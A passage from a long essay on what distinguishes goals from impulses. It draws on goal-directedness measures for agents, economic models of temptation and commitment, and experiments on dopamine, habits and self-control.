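| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict it. If the utility function can reward going left, the mouse's MEG score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function. The mouse that avoids cheese gets the maximum score because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

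In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid towards a target beside a cliff. Its goal-directedness score fell towards zero as the researchers made more of its moves random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

An alternative is to allow any utility function but penalise complicated ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The definition would penalise the goal with an exception for every hologram, but it requires a search through all possible utility functions.

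More seriously for our purposes, MEG applies only to the circumstances in which we observe the agent. The blue-shooting robot could score highly among ordinary blue objects and much lower in a room full of holograms. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that such changes of circumstance strictly limit what we can infer about goals from behaviour.

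A low score may also reflect incompetence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities allow. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. An agent that builds a poor tower of blocks because it is bad at measuring them can still count as fully goal-directed.

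In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no such measure is objective. They point out that in a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. This is less damaging than it seems, because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence, and we could move the mouse to another maze to tell the two apart. Their question about how finely to describe the goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can separate these by offering it bread, but there will always be further descriptions that we haven't separated. The dieter's button raised the same problem, since someone can want to taste a cookie without wanting it in their stomach.

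### Reflexes and flexible impulses

We can apply these tests to an impulse by changing what acting on it would lead to. Suppose the viewer reaches for the remote after the first episode and finds the battery flat. One viewer presses the dead button a few times and goes back to work. Another looks for a new battery, then opens the series on a laptop, but stops on finding that the next episode is a repeat. The first viewer's impulse is close to a reflex, and we can describe it completely by its trigger and the movement that follows. The second viewer's impulse changes with its results, and we would need a long list of reflexes to make the predictions we can make from the short description "wants to know what happens next". Psychologists have used similar tests to separate habits from goal-directed acts.

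Alexander's view therefore fits some impulses much better than others. The smokers who cut down before a tax increase were looking ahead, which the robot's program could not do. An addict who finds a new dealer when the old one moves away is also pursuing an outcome, whether or not a more rational agent inside the addict wants something else.

By this standard, Frankfurt's wanton and his unwilling addict both have the goal of getting the drug, contrary to the endorsement view. Such a goal need not last. The second viewer may search the house for a battery and lose all interest in the series an hour later.

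## Whether choices can show that a want is a temptation

A viewer who resists a second episode and one who never felt drawn to it both close the laptop, but they might have responded differently to an earlier offer to block that episode. The viewer who resisted might have gladly accepted, while the other would have had no use for the offer.

Economists use choices like this to identify temptations, which are options that an agent would prefer in advance not to have. As on the behavioural interpretation, their only evidence is choices, but these include choices about which options to have later.

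### Choosing a menu

David Kreps introduced the setting in 1979. In the first period, an agent chooses a menu, which is a set of options. In the second, it picks one of them. As Lipman and Pesendorfer explain in *Temptation* (2011), there is no reason to study both periods for a standard agent. It values a menu by its best option, so adding a worse one doesn't change the menu's value. Kreps was interested in people who prefer larger menus because they don't yet know what they will feel like having.

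Temptation is an obvious explanation for preferring a smaller menu. Lipman and Pesendorfer imagine someone who struggles to eat less but picks the high-calorie meal whenever it is available. He orders the same meal as someone who simply enjoys it, but unlike that person, he avoids restaurants that serve it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe this kind of agent with two utility functions. The first, *u*, ranks options when the agent can commit to one in advance, so that nothing else is on the menu. The second, *v*, measures how tempting each option is when the time comes to choose. A menu *A* is then worth:

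*W*(*A*) = [highest *u* + *v* in *A*] − [highest *v* in *A*]

In the second period, the agent picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between the two functions. The subtracted term depends on the most tempting option available, whether or not the agent picks it. If the agent picks it, the two *v*s cancel and the menu is worth that option's *u*. If the agent picks something less tempting, the menu is worth less than that option's *u*. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret the shortfall as the cost of self-control.

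Suppose that for the viewer, stopping after one episode has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and watching a second has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop or watch | 10 (by stopping) | 5 | 5 |
| Watch only | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Given both options, the viewer stops, but doing so lowers their utility by 5. The viewer would therefore rather have the second episode blocked, even though they wouldn't have watched it.

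If the *v* of the second episode rises to 8, watching has a *u* + *v* of 12, so the viewer gives in. The menu with both options is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as having to watch. The viewer starts giving in when *v* passes 6, the difference between the two *u*s. Until then, each extra unit of *v* makes the menu one unit worse, so a viewer for whom *v* is 5.9 resists but is hardly better off than one who gives in.

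### Set Betweenness

To apply the formula to real people, we need to know which menu choices fit it. Gul and Pesendorfer's main condition, Set Betweenness, is that if menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*, then a menu that combines them is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. In the example, the menu with both options is worth 5, which lies between 10 and 4.

The condition follows from two assumptions about temptation. One is that an option the agent doesn't choose can't make a menu better. The other is that only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm.

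Gul and Pesendorfer proved that an agent's ranking of menus fits the formula if and only if it satisfies Set Betweenness and the menu versions of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Set Betweenness alone isn't enough. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, keep it but drop independence, and obtain agents who find each further bit of resistance harder than the last. Payró (2025), in *Mixture-betweenness*, develops models of commitment that replace independence with a weaker condition.

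A further theorem supplies the common unit that gambles over outcomes could not. If an agent sometimes resists, its ranking of menus normally fixes *u* and *v* in the same unit. The viewer in the example is indifferent between the menu with both options and a gamble with a one in six chance of "stop only" and a five in six chance of "watch only":

1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5

If we doubled *v* and left *u* unchanged, the viewer would give in, the menu would be worth 4, and the viewer would prefer the gamble. We can therefore measure a temptation by how much worse it makes a menu. This measures its effect on the viewer's choices, which needn't match how strong the craving feels.

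### Giving in every time

In 1955 Robert Strotz described agents who foresee that their tastes will change. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, such an agent always picks the most tempting option and uses *u* only to break ties. In the first period, it values each menu by the *u* of the option it expects to pick. With the original *v* of 5, or any *v* above 0, a Strotz viewer watches the second episode, so the menu with both options is worth 4.

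Gul and Pesendorfer treat this as the limiting case in which resisting takes too much effort ever to be worthwhile. We can approach it by multiplying *v* by ever larger numbers while keeping *u* the same. In the limit, the two functions no longer have a common unit, because the agent never trades one off against the other.

The two models make different predictions about who will want commitment. A Strotz agent wants it only if they expect to give in. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent may also want to remove an option they would have resisted, as some former smokers might welcome a smoking ban because it makes staying off cigarettes easier.

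The models also have different implications for welfare. Strotz's agent has an earlier self and a later self with conflicting preferences, so removing an option that the later self wants can't make both better off. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has one consistent ranking of menus. If that ranking measures welfare, removing the temptation makes the agent better off.

### Experiments on commitment

Marco Casari tested whether people who change their minds also want to bind themselves. Lipman and Pesendorfer report that he offered people a choice between $100 fairly soon and $110 some days later, and then the same choice with both payments further away. Sixty-five percent took the $100 when it was close but the $110 when both payments were distant.

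Casari then let the participants who had reversed their choices commit to the later payment instead of choosing again nearer the time. Of these, 61.5% committed when it was free, and 17.9% when it cost $2 out of the $110.

More than a third of the people who reversed their choice turned down commitment when it was free. They may not have expected to change their minds, or they may have wanted to keep their options open. The low demand for commitment at $2 is harder to interpret. Someone who expects to take the $100 would pay $2 to commit to the later $110 only if they preferred $108 later to the $100, and a person who only just prefers the $110 might not.

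Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers a savings account that stayed locked until the saver reached an amount or a date they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so a standard saver had no reason to want it. Of the customers offered the account, 28.8% opened one, and savings rose significantly compared with a control group. Women whose choices between earlier and later payments reversed were more likely to open one, but the relationship was not significant among men.

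Neither study shows whether the people who committed would have given in. To find out, an experimenter has to give the larger menu to people who asked for a smaller one.

### The story in the envelope

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment with 120 people in New York. Each participant wrote down a strange event from their own life. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised.

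The participants then learned that they would spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, they would have to give the last number shown, and they would earn $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story would be paid for only four of the five answers.

Before starting the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and a choice during the task. Half the time, the computer let participants choose during the task regardless of their ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, favoring the ones they had ranked higher.

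| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| No story, then choice, then story | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% |
| No story first, the other two equal | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% |
| No story and choice equal, then story | Not tempted | 9.2% |
| Choice above both of the others | Wants flexibility | 34.2% |
| No story, then story, then choice | Would feel guilty about choosing the story | 6.7% |

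If people had ranked the menus at random, 7.7% of people would have fallen in the top row. Some may have ranked one menu above another without really caring, so Toussaert also asked how many cents they would give up, or how many extra minutes of the task they would do, to get the menu they ranked higher. Counting only preferences that people would give up money or time for reduces the top row to 23.3%, still about three times what chance would produce. The share of people who fit the pattern that Strotz's model predicts remains at 2.5%.

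Someone who expects to give in half the time would also put the choice second among the three menus. To rule this out, Toussaert paid participants for correctly guessing what another person with the same ranking would do. Only one of the 43 people in the top row guessed that this person would read the story. Of the 27 who faced the choice themselves, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced it.

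Resisting may also have hurt people's performance in a way that others could observe. About 52% of the people without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. The gap was about 19 points after Toussaert adjusted for how likely each person had been to receive each menu. The sample was too small to measure such a difference reliably, but the gap is what we would expect if people were trying not to think about the story.

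Other studies have found people who resist temptation but still want commitment. *Information and Temptation* (2023) tested whether people are tempted by information they do not want. Almost half ranked menus as if they were, but only a small share of those went on to make inconsistent choices. *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) analysed 3,666 food choices in a college canteen. It found no inconsistency over time at the level of whole meals, yet people who exerted self-control took up a commitment device. In five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured the cost of self-control by what people would pay to avoid a temptation. This cost varied with incentives, stress and how much the temptation's intensity fluctuated.

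Toussaert's results are less favourable to Set Betweenness. About two fifths of participants violated it, because they ranked having the choice either first (34.2%) or last (6.7%). The share falls to about a quarter if we count only preferences that people would pay for.

Gul and Pesendorfer knew that the condition excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. Someone might resist a television show or a video game but wear down when both are available. A menu with both would then be worse than a menu with either one alone. People may also be unsure what will tempt them, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) develops a more general theory that allows for this. In February 2025, Merone, Suchy and Toussaert registered a study, *Multidimensional Temptation*, to distinguish these two possibilities, in which about 400 Oxford students rank seven menus of college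 lunches. They have not posted results.

### Paying to go to the gym less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered members commitment contracts that restricted or penalised their later choices, with no chance of a financial gain. Members took up contracts to go more often, but also contracts to go less often.

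Few people are tempted to exercise too much, so some of the members who signed up to go less often may have misunderstood the offer, wanted to please the researchers or liked agreeing to things. If so, the same is probably true of some who signed up to go more often, and we can't treat every such commitment as evidence of temptation. This is less of a problem for Toussaert's result, because random errors wouldn't have made one ranking so much more common than the rest, or predicted so well who would leave the story unread.

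Suchy and Toussaert designed a more direct test in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (2024). They planned to ask 200 people to rank the same menus of meals twice, using three different methods, to see whether their preferences were stable. They finished collecting data in November 2024 but had not posted results when they updated the study's public record in August 2025.

People can also prefer fewer options without feeling tempted. For example, someone who has given up playing the same lottery numbers after many years may feel no pull to buy another ticket but would hate to see those numbers win. They might be happier if the shop stopped selling tickets. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) discusses earlier work that derives this preference from regret, and adds a model in which people expect to scrutinise their choices in hindsight.

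Others may just want to get a decision over with. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could settle a choice about their privacy immediately or leave it for later. Most settled it immediately even when waiting was free, perhaps because they didn't want to come back to it.

Menu choices also depend on how well people predict their own behaviour. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied gym members who paid a monthly fee and went about four times a month. Each visit cost them roughly $17, though they could have paid $10 at the door. Many seem to have paid for visits that they wrongly expected to make.

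In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) found the opposite problem, in which people bound themselves and still failed. Low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. On average they saved much more, but 55% defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the defaulters may have set their penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. Their choices show how much temptation they expected, which was probably less than they later felt.

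A weak penalty doesn't really remove an option, and neither does an app that blocks the next episode but lets the viewer turn the block off in two taps. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes a commitment tool for online video, cites evidence that stricter tools of this kind generally reduce screen time more. Before we infer anything from a viewer's choice of app, we need to know which options the viewer thinks it will leave open.

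### When the menu is tempting too

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that people choose menus before they feel any temptation. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, objects that the menu itself may be tempting. In Noor's example, a dieter knows it would be wiser to book a restaurant that serves only salad, but is already tempted by the thought of tonight's burger and books one that serves both. An observer who relies on menu choices would conclude that burgers don't tempt the dieter.

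In a simplified version of Noor's model, someone who already feels tempted values a menu at:

*W*(*A*) + *w* × [highest *v* in *A*]

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a future temptation appeals now. If *w* is 0.8, the viewer values the three menus as follows:

| | Stop only | Stop or watch | Watch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* of 5, choosing calmly | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| *v* of 5, already tempted | 10 | 9 | 8 |
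| *v* of 8, choosing calmly | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| *v* of 8, already tempted | 10 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

With the moderate temptation, the viewer still wants the second episode blocked, but less than they would in a calm moment. With the strong temptation, "stop only" ranks last, and the option to stop adds nothing to a menu's value. An observer applying Gul and Pesendorfer's theory would conclude that the viewer prefers the second episode even under commitment and isn't tempted by anything. The method would therefore record overwhelming temptations as *u*.

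Noor proposes inferring what people think best from their choices about the more distant future. Many people would take $20 now over $30 in a month, but would choose $30 in two months over $20 in one. Noor concludes that temptations are easier to resist when they are further away. In the model, moving everything one period further away multiplies *w* by another 0.8, to 0.64. With the strong temptation, the two menus that include the second episode are then worth only 4 + 0.64 × 8 = 9.12, so the viewer prefers "stop only". The viewer may therefore be willing to block tomorrow's second episode even if they won't block this afternoon's.

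The results of a retirement savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow fit this prediction. Employees who joined agreed to save part of their next pay rise, so they didn't have to give up any current pay. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi report that 78% of those offered the scheme joined, and 80% of these stayed in it through at least four pay rises. Noor also points to drug treatments for alcohol and heroin addiction, which often fail because patients who want to be treated stop taking the medicine. At each dose, patients must decide again whether to keep the option of drinking or using drugs, and they decide while the temptation is close.

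Noor's objection makes it much harder to infer anything from a lack of demand for commitment, since someone who keeps an option open may find it very tempting. It is less of a problem for the evidence from people who do commit, because a tempting menu would push them towards keeping their options open. Toussaert's participants had seen the experimenter react to the story before they ranked the menus, so some may have been too curious to ask for its removal. If so, her figures underestimate how many people the story tempted.

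Choices about the distant future can also mislead us. They reveal what people think best only if distance weakens temptations more than it weakens concerns that matter. A viewer planning next month's breaks may underestimate how tired they will be and how much they will need a longer break.

### Is *u* the real goal?

Gul and Pesendorfer define *u* by how an agent ranks menus that contain a single option. They prove that it exists and, with some exceptions, that the agent's choices fix it apart from its starting point and unit. Nothing in the proof makes it the agent's real goal. That is an interpretation, and we can see this by writing the same formula another way. Dekel and Lipman (2007), in *Uncertain Temptations*, let *w* stand for *u* + *v* (not the weight in Noor's model), which gives:

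*W*(*A*) = [highest *w* in *A*] − [highest *v* in *A*]

For the original viewer, *w* is 10 for stopping and 9 for watching. We could describe *w* as what the viewer wants, all things considered, and *v* as the source of a discomfort that depends on what else is available. The three menus are still worth 10, 5 and 4, so we couldn't tell from choices between them which description is right. Someone who thinks strength of desire settles an agent's goals might take *w* to represent the viewer's goals, because it determines what the viewer does, while someone who thinks only endorsed desires are goals would probably choose *u*.

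The case for *u* is that people who want to remove an option in advance often disapprove of their desire for it. But people can also want to avoid a desire they approve of. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let 40 people either take $9 or decide how to divide $10 with a stranger, who would never hear about the experiment if they took the $9. Eleven took the $9, though they could have kept the whole $10.

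Lipman and Pesendorfer explain this by treating generosity as the temptation. Suppose keeping all $10 has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and sharing it equally has *u* = 5 and *v* = 3. Someone who has to divide the money will keep it all, since *u* + *v* is 10 for keeping and 8 for sharing, but resisting the temptation to share lowers their utility by 3. The menu is therefore worth 7 to them, and they would rather take the $9. Two of the eleven had in fact intended to give the stranger nothing.

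In this example, *u* ranks the options selfishly. Some of the eleven may have felt they owed the stranger nothing and resented the pressure to share. Others may have thought they ought to share and wanted to avoid being reminded of it. Both groups would rank the menus the same way.

Huckleberry Finn is a more serious case. On the morning he decided to turn Jim in, he might have accepted an arrangement that left him no chance to back out. His *u* would then have been higher for turning Jim in than for protecting him, and his sympathy for Jim would have counted as the temptation.

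## Whether impulses and goals come apart in the mind

Huck's choices between menus could not show whether his sympathy for Jim was one of his goals or an impulse that interfered with them. If impulses and goals are different states of mind with different causes, psychologists and neuroscientists may be able to tell them apart in other ways.

Shaw describes someone who sees another person do something embarrassing, feels an urge to laugh and holds it in to avoid offending them. On Shaw's account, the urge is the start of the laugh itself. This fits the fact that people resist laughing, not the feeling of being about to laugh. The feeling consists partly of involuntary motor imagery, a faint rehearsal of the movement from the inside. Imagery alone isn't enough for an urge, because a tennis player who has practised one shot all day may keep rehearsing it while falling asleep, with no urge to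 get up and play.

People can also control an urge without thinking about it. In another of Shaw's examples, a climber on a difficult crossing feels a panicky urge to retreat but, after years of training, shuts it out at once. The climber does not consider whether to approve of the urge, so resisting an impulse does not always mean that the agent has judged and rejected it.

Shaw's account suggests a difference between urges and goals, though Shaw does not draw the contrast. The urge to laugh is directed at one kind of behaviour, while the goal of not giving offence is directed at an outcome, which the person could achieve by coughing, looking away or leaving the room. The viewer who hunts for a new battery when the remote fails therefore has more than an urge to press a button. An impulse to watch, in the ordinary sense, may combine an urge with a short-lived desire for an outcome.

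### Wanting without liking

People usually assume that an animal works for sugar because it enjoys sugar. For years many neuroscientists also thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced that pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this by measuring enjoyment separately from effort. Rats rhythmically stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human newborns make similar faces. Researchers can drip a solution straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat reacts to the taste without working for it.

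Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in rats. Rats that lose most of their dopamine this way will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. Some of the rats had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the two brain regions that mattered most, yet they reacted normally to sugar and quinine. They could still learn to dislike a taste that came before nausea, and diazepam, a sedative, still made food more palatable to them.

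The urge to eat can also increase without any increase in enjoyment. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had earlier used an electrode to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus in rats, which made the rats eat eagerly for as long as the current was on. The rats showed no extra signs of enjoying the food, and if anything showed more disgust.

By contrast, Linda Parker's laboratory reported that a drug that blocks dopamine gradually reduced rats' enjoyment of a taste when it lasted more than a few minutes. The finding did not replicate when the laboratories re-examined it together.

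According to Berridge and Robinson, dopamine contributes "wanting", in quotation marks, or incentive salience, which is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal. *The Addict in Us all* (2014) contrasts these desires with "cognitive desires". An addict's better goals may express cognitive desires even while a powerful craving opposes them.

These rat experiments are evidence against the view that desire is identical to pleasure. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo held that view on the grounds that both consist in dopamine release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the experiments as evidence for the rival view that dopamine is at most one cause of pleasure.

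The dopamine experiments distinguish motivation from enjoyment, but they do much less to separate impulses from goals. A rat without dopamine pursues nothing, though it enjoys sugar as much as ever. If dopamine drove only impulses, the rat should still pursue food, but more calmly. Losing "wanting" seems to remove an animal's goals as well as its cravings.

### The salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed how quickly an urge can appear. They taught rats that when a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater would follow. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar, and another lever signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

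The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their interest in the other levers didn't rise, and their attraction to the salt lever partly reversed when their sodium levels recovered.

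*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports a related effect in the brain. The taste of salt normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

The rats had no pleasant memories of this salt, so memories of past pleasure cannot explain their behaviour. But more than 80% of them also made "liking" faces towards the end of the lever's appearances, and they plainly enjoyed the salt when they tasted it again, so this is not a case of wanting without liking.

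The rats gnawed on a piece of metal, which contains no salt. We might expect an animal whose goal was salt to look for some. But salt had always arrived in their mouths without their doing anything, so they had never learned a better way to get it. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would have ignored a better way if they had known one.

Other experiments suggest that learned actions follow different rules. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that when the hunger of rats trained to press a lever for food changes, they often keep pressing until they have eaten that food in the new state. An animal's attraction to a cue can change as soon as its bodily state does, but the value it puts on an outcome it works for may not change until it has experienced that outcome in the new state. This is better evidence for two kinds of motivation than the dopamine experiments are. But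 it comes from rats, and people can often predict that they won't want lunch after a large breakfast without trying it.

### When the reward loses its value

Psychologists who study learning have a strict test for whether an action is goal-directed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, which Adams and Dickinson devised for rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed it pellets until it is full, or make it ill after it eats them, and return it to the lever. No pellets come during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new. If it presses less than it would for food it still wants, it must know what the lever produces and care about the result. If it keeps pressing, the action is a habit triggered by the surroundings. Rats usually stop after moderate training but often carry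 on after very long training.

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same change in people. They had 31 people press keys for two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time. Two of the attempts closely copied Tricomi's experiment. In one, with 64 people, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group 1,897. In the other, with 51 people, the averages were 11,407 and 2,105. In both, people with long and short training cut back equally on the snack they were tired of. When the researchers told the 51 people to respond only for the snack they still wanted, participants pressed on about 22 of 27 occasions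 for that snack and fewer than 3 of 27 for the other.

Eva Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and a group led by Rani Gera repeated it in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. Neither group found an effect of longer training. But many of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only a day of training, and both groups suggested that the task creates habits so fast that further training adds little.

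Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. People who are full know that nobody will make them eat the snacks they earn, and may keep pressing because they want them for later. To rule this out, the researchers used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on the response that now lost them money (the flexible group), and the other 36 cut back less. Longer training did not make people less flexible and, if anything, made them more so. The flexible group included 40 of the 52 students with three days' training, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day's. The less flexible students also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant, so some had probably misunderstood the instructions. The researchers then reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies and again found that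 people pressed more for a snack if their liking for it had not fallen much.

The same difficulty came up with Sam and the wasabi. A person who keeps pressing may be acting out of habit or may have a goal the experimenter hasn't thought of.

Two other approaches have had mixed results. In one, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward the same but changed how people earned it. At first, pressing a key brought coins 60% of the time and not pressing brought none. Later, not pressing brought coins 90% of the time. Across three experiments, people gave up a well-practised response as readily as one they had practised a quarter as much.

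Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment onto people's own phones. Participants could open an app at any time to dig for gold worth real money, at a small cost per visit. After three days or ten, a message told them that their warehouse was full, so further digging that day would earn nothing. Visits fell by an estimated 88% or so in the group with short training and by 72% to 77% in the two groups with long training, as habit theory predicts. However, a separate score for how far each individual adapted was almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45).

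Habits show up more clearly when people have to hurry. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 57 people over six days, for 1,440 trials each, to respond to four pictures with one of two actions. They then told roughly half the participants that the correct action for two of the pictures had switched. People made the old response about 28 percentage points more often when they had less than half a second to prepare than when they had more than a second. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found that overtrained people favoured practised responses at around half a second to a second, but that this effect had mostly disappeared by three seconds.

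Rafei and colleagues told the remaining participants that one of the rewards was no longer worth having. They withheld about 83% of responses for that reward even when they had the least time, and more time made no significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for a general tendency to do nothing when rushed, extra time helped a little, but far less than in the group with the switched actions.

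These results help to explain why a viewer might press "next episode" before noticing. They don't apply to a craving that lasts through the closing credits, which usually counts as goal-directed under the devaluation test. A viewer who goes back to work after learning that the next episode is a repeat stops because the reward has lost its value. An addict who stops buying from a dealer after learning that the drug is fake also passes the test, whether or not the addict endorses wanting the drug. The test separates these cravings from habits, but it doesn't separate an impulse from a considered plan.

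### Next week's snack

Bodily states such as hunger could create impulses that have nothing to do with a person's plans, or they could change what is worth planning for. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some snacks were healthy, such as fruit, and others were unhealthy, such as chocolate. The researchers varied whether people chose just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and at which of these times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

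| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

A week later the researchers brought the snacks and let people choose again. Far more people took an unhealthy snack than had asked for one in advance.

The economist George Loewenstein had proposed an explanation for behaviour like this in *Out of Control* (1996). He called hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire and drug craving visceral factors. While they last, they make people want particular things much more, often without changing what people think is good for them in the long run. People not in such a state tend to underestimate how strongly it will affect them, and afterwards they find it hard to understand why they acted as they did.

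Comparing the columns shows that people took their future hunger into account, which seems sensible, since a chocolate bar is worth more to someone who needs the energy. Comparing the rows shows that hunger on the day of the choice also raised the share choosing unhealthy snacks, by 22 points in one column and 16 in the other. This is harder to justify, because being hungry that day doesn't affect how good a snack will be a week later.

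The change of mind when the snacks arrived is more ambiguous. It has the same form as the viewer's reversal, and people may have given in to a temptation they had hoped to avoid. Or they may have chosen fruit in advance because a choice about next week is an easy way to feel virtuous. The experiment measures how far the two choices differ, but not which of them expresses the person's goal.

Bodily states can also carry information that a plan lacks. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes how food becomes more pleasant to people who are hungry, warmth to people who are cold, and seawater to an animal short of sodium. A rat that stuck to its earlier dislike of salt when it was short of sodium would be worse off. The woman who resolves to do without an epidural and then asks for one may also be worse off if she sticks to her plan.

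### A week of desires

Laboratory studies concentrate on conflicts, so they cannot show how often impulses and goals conflict in ordinary life. Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues studied this in *Everyday Temptations* (2012). They gave smartphones to 205 adults in Germany and signalled them seven times a day for a week. At each signal, people reported whether they were feeling a desire or had just felt one, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their personal goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

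The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, drink or sleep. About 47% of these conflicted at least somewhat with another goal, and they tried to resist about 42%. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and on 70% of those they did not resist.

So about half of everyday desires conflicted with nothing the person was aware of. Someone who is hungry at noon and has lunch is following both an impulse and a plan, and it would be odd to count only the plan as a goal. This makes it hard to accept that impulses as such aren't goals. The endorsement view can accommodate these desires, since people presumably approve of most of them. But the climber's case suggests that many desires come and go before the person considers whether to approve.

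The difference between 17% and 70% suggests that people often succeed in controlling themselves, although the desires they try to resist may be the ones that are easier to resist. The study also relied on what people noticed and were willing to report. If Shaw is right that an urge differs from the experience of it, participants may have had urges they didn't feel. The researchers asked people whether their desires conflicted with their goals, and so took the distinction between the two for granted. The answers show that people draw this distinction easily, but not that it corresponds to a division in the mind. A participant like Sheila, who says she wants a job, could report a conflict with a goal that has little influence on what she does.

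### Utility in choosing and utility in living

The difference between "wanting" and "liking" resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between decision utility and experienced utility. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin define decision utility as the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility as how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is as the person lives through it. Experienced utility is closer to Bentham's notion, and in principle we could measure it moment by moment and add up the results.

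An experiment that Kahneman and others published in 1993 shows how impulses and goals can differ. They had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people judged the trials by their memories, which depended heavily on the worst moment and the end, and hardly at all on how long the pain lasted.

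The longer trial had more decision utility for most participants, but less experienced utility. Nothing suggests that they felt an impulse to suffer for an extra 30 seconds. They presumably wanted less pain but were wrong about which trial was less painful. Mistakes as well as temptations can therefore make decision utility differ from a person's goals.

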